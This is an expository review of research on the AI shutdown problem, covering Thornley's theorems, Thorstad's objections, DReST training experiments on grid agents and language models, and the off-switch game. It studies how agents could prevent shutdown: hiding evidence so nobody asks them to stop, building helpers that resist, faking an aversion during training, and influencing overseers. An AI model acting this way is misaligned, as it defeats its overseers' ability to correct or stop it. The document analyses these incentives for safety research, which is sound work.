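An agent might keep running, or it might follow the same trajectory until the shutdown button is pressed and it stops. If its preferences are complete, it finds running at least as good as stopping, or stopping at least as good as running.

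If running is at least as good as stopping, the patient agent can improve on running by giving up e now for the larger gain later. It prefers this improved trajectory to stopping, even though it loses e. If stopping is at least as good as running, the agent could run in a way that gains an extra e now but loses more later. It likes this less than ordinary running, and therefore less than stopping, so it would give up the extra e to be shut down.

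Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than 50 facts today and nothing tomorrow. Suppose also that it doesn't care about an extra day without discoveries before it shuts down. Then finding 50 facts today and nothing tomorrow is as good to it as finding 50 today and shutting down before tomorrow's work. So it will give up 50 facts today to avoid being off tomorrow.

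If the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per day, this requires 101γ > 50, so γ = 0.5 is enough. With γ = 0.9 the agent would give up as many as 90 facts, and with γ = 0.99 as many as 99.

Thornley considers making agents less patient, but thinks that any loss of patience makes an agent less useful or leaves it willing to give up something to control the button. An agent with no patience would seem to people to be "flailing wildly". Hudson's myopic agent may be an exception, because the long-term planning happens in the predictions that set its reward. If an agent remains somewhat patient, people would have to ensure that interfering with the button always means giving up more than the agent is willing to lose.

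### How much of expected utility theory the incentive needs

The three theorems need different conditions.

| Condition | Preference leads to interference | Balance is fragile | Patience raises the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu-independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Yes | No | No |
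| Backward induction | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers for success at each step, and patience | No | No | Yes |

Maximising expected utility is enough to give an agent an incentive to prevent its shutdown if it prefers to stay on and doesn't mind interfering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result for an agent that can't fully observe its situation. If such an agent maximises expected discounted reward, it never chooses to shut down while it expects strictly more from continuing. This result concerns an off action that the agent can take itself, so it doesn't cover attempts to stop somebody else from switching it off.

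However, the theorem that leads from preference to interference doesn't require an agent to maximise expected utility. It requires neither completeness nor *continuity*. Continuity rules out, for example, an outcome so bad that no gain could justify even the tiniest chance of it. An agent that met both of these conditions as well as the other six would be an expected utility maximiser. The theorem therefore also covers agents that lack completeness, continuity or both, whereas the 2015 theorems of Soares and colleagues assume an expected utility maximiser.

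Suppose a robot has no view about whether delivering a cup of coffee is better or worse than watering five plants, and that a sixth plant wouldn't change this. We can't represent these preferences by assigning a single number to each outcome. But the robot still prefers delivering coffee to doing nothing, which is enough for it to choose Prevent when its only task is to deliver coffee.

The full theory also determines exactly how much the agent will give up to make shutdown less likely. If coffee is worth 10 and Prevent lowers the chance of a press from 20 to 5 per cent, an expected utility maximiser will give up as much as 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to choose Prevent. The weaker conditions determine what the agent does when interference requires no sacrifice, and how much it would give up to replace certain shutdown with certain survival, but not how much it would give up for a modest reduction in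 risk.

Indifference to attempted button manipulation differs from the other conditions because it restricts what the agent cares about. Expected utility theory lets an agent value anything, including never having touched the button. An agent can therefore violate this condition and still be rational by the theory's standards.

### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out that people would normally ask the agent to shut down before pressing the button. The theorem describes how an agent acts on its unconditional preference between running and stopping, whereas his dog obeyed because of a preference conditional on being asked. He therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may make this request, and argues that the request can change both the agent's beliefs and the trajectories it compares.

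A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. Suppose a robot values coffee at 10, being off at 0 and a catastrophe at −10,000, and thinks that carrying on has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Carrying on is then worth about 9.9 to it. If somebody urgently asks it to stop, and it raises its estimate to 1 in 100, carrying on is worth about −90. The robot now prefers its pressed prospect and all six conditions still hold, so by Thornley's theorem it chooses Press, which leads to shutdown.

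A request can also strengthen the incentive to resist. If the robot cares only about coffee, the request makes a press more likely without giving the robot any reason to value coffee less. If the chance of a press under Leave rises from 20 to 90 per cent, while Prevent still reduces it to 5 per cent, the robot's gain from Prevent rises from 1.5 to 8.5. This part of Thorstad's reply therefore works only if the agent cares about the harm it might do and treats the request as evidence of that harm.

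He also argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if all else is equal. Such an agent violates indifference to attempted button manipulation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it once somebody has made a request. It might still be indifferent to touching the button when nobody has asked it to stop. How much it has to care in order to obey depends on what it would gain by defying the request. For the robot in the last example not to choose Prevent, the penalty it assigns to defiance would have to be more than 8.5.

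An agent that honours requests may still have a reason to prevent people from making them. Suppose a robot that always obeys has spilled coffee on the carpet, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will see the stain and ask it to stop. It gets 10 units of reward if it isn't stopped and none if it is, so it expects 8. If hiding the stain reduces its reward by 0.5 but ensures that nobody asks, it expects 9.5. It would leave the stain visible only if it also cared about not hiding things from people. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not prevent requests, but in his model the agent acts only after a person has decided whether to make one.

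### Whether training can produce a reliable aversion

Thornley considered training an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but doubts that people could rely on the result. In his example, the agent gets a lower reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, and after enough attempts it reliably lets the person through. But it may have learned only not to block the way. It could still talk people out of pressing the button, threaten them, build a decoy button, or create versions of itself that ignore the button. Designers can train against each method they think of, but nobody understands these systems well enough to tell whether an agent is averse to interfering in general or only to specific methods.

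The general aversion is also hard to define. Thornley later pointed out that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user. The difference depends partly on what people want, which is complicated, and he expects simpler conditions to be easier to train.

Even a general aversion might be too weak, just as the penalty that would stop the coffee robot from disabling its switch would not stop a more patient robot. Thornley worries that an agent might leave the button alone throughout training and later find an opportunity good enough to outweigh its aversion. A patient agent may also be willing to give up a lot to find a method that its training missed.

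Thornley gives four reasons why training might fail: designers might reward the wrong behaviour, the agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, people can't check which lesson it has learned, and it might begin to work against them partway through training. His earlier post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), explains the fourth reason. An agent that already has a goal it could pursue better by staying on might pretend to dislike interfering, so that training doesn't give it a real dislike.

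Thorstad replies that people need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop. He argues that the difficulty of making agents always do what people want doesn't show that an agent would do this, just as his dog doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. Thornley's doubts are a good reason not to treat a trained aversion as a guarantee, but they don't show how likely an agent is to defy an urgent request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, found that one language model failed to comply with 0.9 per cent of shutdown requests in one set of software tasks and 11.7 per cent in another, although these were ordinary tasks with no catastrophe at stake.

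## Agents that do not compare all outcomes, or that rank safety first

An expected utility maximiser can give every outcome a single number only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. One is completeness, which requires that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Another is continuity, which requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Continuity rules out a good that outweighs every amount of another.

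Dropping either axiom does not by itself remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, since Thornley's first theorem assumes neither. The effect depends on which comparisons violate the axiom. One design makes short and long runs incomparable, and another ranks safety above any amount of task performance.

### No preference between a short run and a long one

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. A POST-agent may strongly prefer one five-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any five-step trajectory and any six-step one.

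"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it can have either, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though he always takes mint with chips over plain mint. If he were indifferent between pistachio and mint, he would always choose mint with chips over pistachio. He calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*. It can't be represented by assigning each option a single number, because the number for pistachio would have to equal both the number for mint and the higher number for mint with chips.

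If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, any slight improvement to either run makes the agent prefer it. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the runs, it can still lack a preference after one of them is improved. A POST-agent's gap survives every improvement, so an agent with no preference between one coffee in a short run and two in a long run also has none between one coffee in a short run and a thousand in a long one. Thornley's own gap between mint and pistachio ice cream is narrower, since he would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it, but he sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size.

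Critics worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences would lose out in a series of trades. It might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something it likes less than what it had. To prevent this, it might fill in its missing preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint once it has given up the chips. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past choices affect present preferences. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know that an agent can do it.

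### Why the agent does not choose at random whether to resist

Thornley argues that a POST-agent's random choice between lengths would not lead it to resist shutdown about half the time, because an agent in the real world never gets to choose a length outright. Whatever it does, it has some chance of shutting down early and some chance of shutting down late. He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give a positive probability to exactly the same lengths, and a POST-agent can have preferences between such lotteries. He argues that a competent agent will always face choices of this kind, because an agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that probability, whatever evidence it saw.

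The next condition is that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If an ice cream shop gives away a free cone and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the spin. Applied to a POST-agent, this condition yields *Neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths. POST covers only single trajectories, so Thornley either trains the agent to also lack preferences between lotteries of different lengths, or derives this from three further conditions, one of which is that the agent's preferences are never circular.

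He illustrates Neutrality with an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the agent resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip but is much more likely to get a second step of work.

| Action | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

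An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown brings one more paperclip in each column, so this agent allows shutdown. It would do the same if the second step brought a million paperclips under either action.

This argument assumes that resisting always leaves the agent with fewer resources for making paperclips. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since resisting takes time and energy. If it took neither, as in Russell's example of the button that switches off the human, Neutrality would not settle the choice and the agent might choose at random. Such an agent would still be less dangerous than an expected utility maximiser, which would certainly press the button.

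Thornley discusses two other exceptions. First, an agent might block the shutdown button by accident, for example by building its factory on top of it because that was the most convenient site. Having several independent buttons would make it unlikely that the agent blocked them all by accident. Second, an agent might take surviving an attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make, say, 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting is then worse if the agent stops after one step but better if it continues, so Neutrality again does not settle which option it prefers. Thornley expects such an agent to make only a feeble attempt, because surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the agent would rather raise its chance of a second step from 0.1 to 0.1001 than to 0.9.

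### Ignoring the probabilities of different lengths

Neutrality alone does not settle many ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent that manages its user's money can earn $1 today, or invest and earn $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Earning the dollar is better if the agent shuts down tonight, and investing is better if it doesn't.

Thornley's stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, settles such cases. The agent works out the expected utility of an action for each possible length and adds the results. It chooses X over Y if

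Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. Earning the dollar today scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the action. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

Thornley derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality by assuming that the agent meets all the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness and continuity, when it compares lotteries of one fixed length. He also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, and that swapping part of a lottery for something the agent likes equally makes no difference to it, provided the swap leaves the probabilities of the lengths unchanged.

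The designers must also decide how much a unit of utility in a short run counts relative to a unit in a long one. They set this by training the agent to be indifferent between two specific gambles. Their choice can make the agent act as if early shutdown were likely or unlikely, but never as if its own actions affected the probability of shutdown.

Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save for next year. The agent doesn't need to believe anything false, since it can know that it could avoid shutdown and give that possibility no weight.

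A neutral agent can still protect itself from traffic. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car has not shut down, and its trajectory continues. A litter-collecting robot will therefore wait at a busy road if waiting gives it a certain score of 3 and crossing gives it an even chance of scoring 4 or 0.

Neutrality+ does not remove every incentive to interfere. A neutral agent may try to make its shutdown depend on good or bad news, like the agent that builds an arm to press its button after an unlucky coin toss. In Thornley's example, the agent earns $1 on each of the first two days. A coin toss then decides whether a third day would bring $3 or nothing, and people will probably shut the agent down before the third day if the news is good. The agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown for it after good news. If there is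 a third day, the robot makes it more likely to be profitable. The agent's score for a three-day run therefore rises from 2.5 to about 3.3, while its score for a two-day run stays at 2.

If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, but the same calculation shows that it would pay up to about 42 cents. In defence, Thornley argues that such commitments will usually take more resources than they are worth, and that the way of making them that takes the fewest resources will usually be in plain sight, because a neutral agent won't spend resources on secrecy. Both points depend on how many resources commitments take in practice.

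Thornley also acknowledges that a neutral agent might build helpers that resist shutdown. He points out that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would be neutral too. Making a capable helper that wasn't neutral would probably require new training, which people could watch for.

### A reward for varying the length of a run

Standard training tends to produce agents with fixed preferences between trajectory lengths. A Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, so a fully trained agent may always choose the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) to prevent this.

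The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. Each time, it receives less reward if it chooses a length that it has already chosen often. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random. In round i, the reward for picking up a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen, N is the number of times it has chosen that length before, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, choosing the long run again multiplies the agent's reward by 0.9, and choosing the short run multiplies it by about 1.11.

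Thornley and colleagues measure the result in two ways. *Neutrality* as a score (as opposed to the condition above) is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l).

With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose:

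Σ Pr(l) × E(coins | l) / max E(coins | l).

They prove that any policy that earns the highest expected DReST reward over more than one round gets the maximum score on both.

In the main experiment by Thornley and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ends after four steps unless the agent enters a particular square, which adds four more. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, using a simple learning method that stores a separate entry for each situation. The ordinary agents almost always extended the run and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents extended it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 in the longer runs and the coin worth 2 in the shorter ones.

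The formula divides by m, which the designers of a more capable agent might not know. Thornley and colleagues therefore left m out in another grid, where one run offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin whose value they varied. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agents' choices were never more lopsided than about 89 to 11. This means a rough estimate of m may be enough.

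### Tests on neural networks and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and ran each for 100 million steps with five random starting points.

A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt describes a task with four options: a better and a worse short run, and a better and a worse long run. The training set has 2,048 prompts, and the 500 test prompts involve different kinds of task. The baseline for each language model is the same model before this training.

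| Agent | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, comparison | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner, same grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, new tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama, new tasks | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The DReST networks were more useful than the ordinary networks on new grids, which Cullen and colleagues had not expected. The ordinary networks did better on the grids used in training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

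Agents are trained to choose lengths at random in a game because the theory predicts that such agents will also refuse to give up score to delay shutdown. The later version tests this prediction with 500 prompts of a kind the language models had not seen in training. In each prompt, as in the paperclip example's choice between allowing and resisting shutdown, making early shutdown less likely raises the expected score but lowers the score for every possible length.

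Qwen gave this option an average probability of 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama gave it 0.42 before and 0.23 afterwards. The share of prompts on which it was the model's most likely answer fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama. The second measure makes the result look more complete than it is, because a model that drew its answers from its probabilities would still choose the option in roughly a quarter of cases, while a neutral agent would never choose it.

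Three further sets of 200 prompts tested what the models had learned. A neutral agent should make early shutdown less likely when doing so also raises the score for every length. Qwen favoured doing this, but Llama still tended not to. Llama seems to have learned a rule closer to "leave the shutdown time alone" than to Neutrality. That rule may be safer, but it is not the one in Thornley's proof.

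In the first version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model the chance to reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. The ordinarily trained version did so in 91 of 100 prompts, and the DReST version in 47. All these agents chose between options in grids or short prompts, and none carried out a long task on a real computer.

### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that an agent can score high on usefulness and still lose a lot. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet both agents get the maximum usefulness score, because each collects all it can in the time it has. If the long run offered more coins, the neutral agent would lose more by sometimes choosing the short run.

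There is no limit to how many coins a neutral agent can lose, but if two run lengths are equally likely, a fully useful neutral agent still gets on average at least half of what it could have had. For example, if the best short run brings 1 coin and the best long run brings 99, an ordinary agent gets 99 and a neutral agent gets 50 on average.

Thorstad compares this agent to somebody who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and who overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, about paying a shady character $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing to pay is a mistake because the driver would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge that the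 agent reasons badly, but its users may still want the coins.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of "useful". They chose it because an agent that maximised coins would have to prefer longer runs, and so might resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that agents in the real world would follow Neutrality+, and so would invest and plan instead of choosing at random how long to run. If people want such an agent to work for longer, they can leave it on. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether these agents would be useful in the ordinary sense.

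Thornley's own example suggests that the loss could be much greater than half. An agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running the next day, it adds another $100. Honest work gives it a 99 per cent chance of that, and theft only a 1 per cent chance. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. A neutral agent steals, because theft brings $1 more whether or not the agent is still running the next day.

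Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to care about breaking the law, repeating this each time it does something reckless. The reply is reasonable for thefts of $2, but it assumes that people notice each harm and can recover from it. The threat of shutdown also does not deter an agent that ignores how its conduct affects its chance of being shut down.

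Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it.

### Putting safety ahead of the task

An agent with *lexicographic* preferences ranks outcomes as a dictionary orders words. It compares them first by safety, and by task performance only if they tie on safety. If each outcome is written as (safety, cups of coffee), the agent prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1,000,000). These preferences violate continuity, because no number of cups makes up for any loss of safety.

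Ranking safety first effectively makes the penalty LeCun proposed infinite. A patient enough robot with an endless task would disable its switch despite any finite penalty.

Dropping continuity does not by itself stop a robot from disabling its switch. A robot that ranked coffee first and used safety only to break ties would also violate continuity, yet it would disable its switch for the smallest gain in expected coffee. The design works only if the robot's first priority includes leaving the switch alone. Such a robot is not indifferent to having interfered, so it also violates one of the conditions of Thornley's first theorem. Its designers still have to define what counts as interfering.

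A strict ranking also makes the task almost irrelevant when outcomes are uncertain, because two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk. If carrying coffee down the corridor has a one-in-a-billion chance of blocking someone's way to the switch, and standing still has none, the robot stands still forever. Its designers could tell it to treat tiny risks as zero, but many tiny risks can add up to a large one.

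A single discounted reward can rule out voluntary shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi avoids this problem by giving the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, the scores are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that higher-priority scores dominate lower-priority ones, and the task score has an upper limit.

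The limit on the task reward matters because no finite weight on deference could outweigh an unlimited reward. Suppose the task score lies between 0 and 10, and disobeying an order to stop lowers the deference score by 1. If deference has a weight of 11, disobedience that is certain lowers the total by 11, which is more than the task can add. But a weighted sum is still a single number, so it only approximates a strict ranking of deference above the task. An action that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of disobedience lowers the expected total by only 0.011, which a small gain on the task can outweigh. The robot can therefore fetch coffee despite tiny risks, but it will also accept some risk to safety for the sake of the task.

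The five scores change what the agent expects, so that after an order to stop, continuing is worth less than shutting down. This is consistent with the result about a single reward. Nayebi's guarantee assumes that designers can specify or train each score with only small errors, and that the agent plans almost optimally. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, the guarantee limits the probability of a safety violation but doesn't reduce it to zero. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the safety requirements.

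Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon (2025) argue for dropping both axioms in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Ordinary numbers are "Archimedean", meaning that enough copies of a small amount always exceed a larger one. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one good to outweigh any quantity of another, as safety outweighs coffee in the pairs above. Benavoli and his co-authors consider Thornley's version of the shutdown problem and the problem of an assistant that has to learn what its user wants. They conclude that solving these problems requires an agent that reasons under uncertainty and has incomplete, non-Archimedean preferences.

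This would be too strong as a claim about every way to remove the incentive. An agent with a correction term has other failings, but it is indifferent to the overall chance that the button is pressed, even though its preferences are complete and its utilities are ordinary numbers.

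## A robot that is unsure what its user wants

An agent can maximise expected utility, with complete preferences and no correction term, and still have a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a robot whose reward is the value of its actions to its user, where the user knows that value but the robot doesn't.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell bases a general approach to AI on the same idea. The machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out unsure what these are and learns about them from what people do. Russell points out that in the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but mostly kept assuming that it knows its objective.

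### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot has one possible action, worth U to the human. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch so that she can't stop it. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
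|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

Both players receive these payoffs, because the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility. The robot therefore differs from an employee, who has separate interests and needs wages or bonuses as a reason to serve the employer's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't write down her utility function correctly, so the robot is still uncertain about it when the game begins.

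This game has no penalty for waiting or for bypassing the switch, and it ends after one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present it as an abstract model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves out deception, force and repeated interactions.

### The hotel booking, worked three ways

Rob, the assistant from Russell's hotel example, can book the hotel, do nothing, or propose the booking to Alice and wait for her answer. In each of the following cases, Alice rejects 40 per cent of proposals.

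In the first case, Rob is certain that the booking is worth 10 to the user, but she rejects 40 per cent of proposals at random. Booking at once is worth 10, while waiting for her answer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 because she might reject a booking she would value, so Rob books without asking.

In the second case, Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, but Alice still rejects at random. Her answer doesn't depend on the value, so a booking is worth 10 on average whether she approves it or rejects it. Waiting is again worth 6 and booking is worth 10, so Rob bypasses Alice as it did when it was certain, even though it is now very unsure what she wants.

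In the third case, Rob has the same uncertainty, but Alice knows her own mind and approves the booking only if it's worth at least 0 to her. Values from 0 to 60 make up 60 per cent of the range and average 30. Values from −40 to 0 make up the other 40 per cent, and she rejects all of them. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

| Rob's belief about the value | Alice's rejections | Book at once | Wait |
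|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10 | At random | 10 | 6 |
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | At random | 10 | 6 |
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | Only when she would lose | 10 | 18 |

### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

The second case is an instance of the rule that an agent can replace a spread of possible rewards with their average. To see why the rule holds in a Markov decision process, fix a policy and count how often, on average, it leads the agent to each state, discounting later visits. The value of the policy is the sum over all states of

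(expected discounted visits) × (reward in that state).

Suppose the agent gives probability q to one reward function, R₁, and 1 − q to another, R₂. If the policy leads to the same visits whichever function is correct, its expected value is the sum of

(expected discounted visits) × (qR₁ + (1 − q)R₂).

When an agent is unsure of its reward function, any policy's expected value is the value it would have if the average reward were known to be correct. The best policy for the average reward is therefore also the best for the uncertain agent.

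Suppose the greenhouse robot has water for one tray, either tomatoes or orchids. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only the tomatoes matter and a 40 per cent chance that only the orchids do. Watering the tray that matters is worth 1. The robot waters the tomatoes and expects a reward of 0.6, just as it would if it knew that tomatoes were worth 0.6 and orchids 0.4. If a label on the shelf showed which plants mattered, the robot could read it and water the right tray every time, for a reward of 1. Its choice of tray would then depend on which reward function was correct, so the average reward function would no longer be enough to work out the best policy.

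Uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent safer to switch off. If the coffee robot thought a cup was equally likely to be worth 5 or 15, and could never find out which, it would give up exactly as much to disable its off switch as a robot certain it was worth 10. Russell therefore distinguishes his approach from the usual one by the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it is running.

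### The value of free information

A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which Neth sets out in this connection, says that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. In symbols,

Σ p(E) max E[U | E] ≥ max E[U].

The right side is the expected utility of the best action the agent can choose now. The left side is its expected utility if it first learns which of several pieces of evidence E is true, then takes the best action given that evidence. The sum weights each result by p(E), the probability of that evidence.

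This holds because the agent could always ignore the evidence and take the action it would have taken anyway. If it always did so, its expected utility, averaged over all the possible evidence, would be exactly the right-hand side. It takes a different action only when the evidence leads it to expect that action to be better. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly.

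In the hotel example, if Alice rejects the booking, Rob learns that it is worth −20 on average, so doing nothing is better. If she approves it, Rob learns that it is worth 30 on average, so booking is better. When Rob waits, Alice makes the choice, but she chooses what Rob would choose if it had her answer and could still decide for itself. So when she never errs, deferring to her is as good as learning her answer and then deciding.

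### The incentive to wait

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead. (This π is a function and has nothing to do with circles.) Waiting is worth E[πU], acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, as the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[πU] − max{E[U], 0}.

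Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of two differences, so

Δ = min{E[−U(1 − π)], E[πU]}.

The first term in the brackets is how much better waiting is than acting. It equals the losses the human prevents by pressing the switch, minus the gains she prevents. The second term is how much better waiting is than switching off.

If the human is rational in the sense of the game, π is 1 when U is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. She then stops only harmful actions and allows no harmful ones, so

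Δ = min{E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0)}.

Neither term can be negative, so with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. This proves the first part of Theorem 1. The second part is that waiting is strictly better than either alternative if the robot also gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, because both terms are then above 0.

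For the hotel, the two terms are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18. The smaller is 8, which matches the difference between 18 for waiting and 10 for booking.

The theorem applies however confident the robot is. Neth gives the example of a Rob who considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, and so is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still waits, but gains only 0.5. If being interrupted at work were worth −1 to Alice, this Rob would book without asking, while the Rob with an incentive of 8 would still ask. The guarantee that a robot always waits therefore depends on the assumption that asking does not inconvenience its user.

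### A robot that wants the human to decide

Rob is not indifferent to shutdown. Before it hears from Alice, running without her input is worth 10 to it and being off is worth 0, so it would give up something to avoid a shutdown unrelated to the hotel. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner will knock out its plug while it waits for Alice's answer, the value of waiting falls from 18 to 16.2. Rob would therefore give up to 1.8 to have a guard fitted over the plug.

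Rob would also give up something to keep Alice's reject button working. If the button has a 25 per cent chance of failing, in which case the booking goes ahead, waiting is worth 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 10 = 16 instead of 18, so Rob would give up as much as 2 to have it repaired. An agent with the correction term from *Corrigibility* would give up nothing for this repair, because its expected utility doesn't depend on how likely the button is to be pressed.

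Once Alice has rejected the booking, making it anyway would be worth −20 to Rob, so Rob would rather be off. But Rob has no reason to switch itself off before she answers, because it would lose the 18 it expects from waiting. Unlike the coffee robot's, Rob's attitude to being off depends on Alice's reasons.

### A known reward

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth some number u. Its incentive to wait follows directly from the definition of Δ. If u is positive, the best alternative is to act, so

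Δ = πu − u = −u(1 − π).

If u is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, so

Δ = πu.

(The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, as it does the corresponding cases in its proof of Theorem 2.)

Neither expression can be above 0. The first is 0 only if the human is certain to approve a good action, and the second only if she is certain to stop a bad one. This gives Corollary 1, which states that a robot with a known reward finds waiting optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. Even then, waiting only ties with the robot's best alternative. In the first hotel case, u is 10 and π is 0.6, so Δ is −10 × 0.4 = −4.

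Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cooperative robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about the human's preferences and her ability to choose in line with them. This is true in their game but not of machines in general, since shutdown-seeking agents accept shutdown even though they know their reward exactly. The game also assigns no value to Alice being consulted. If she valued making the final decision at 5, a Rob certain of everything would get 6 + 5 = 11 by waiting, compared with 10 by booking.

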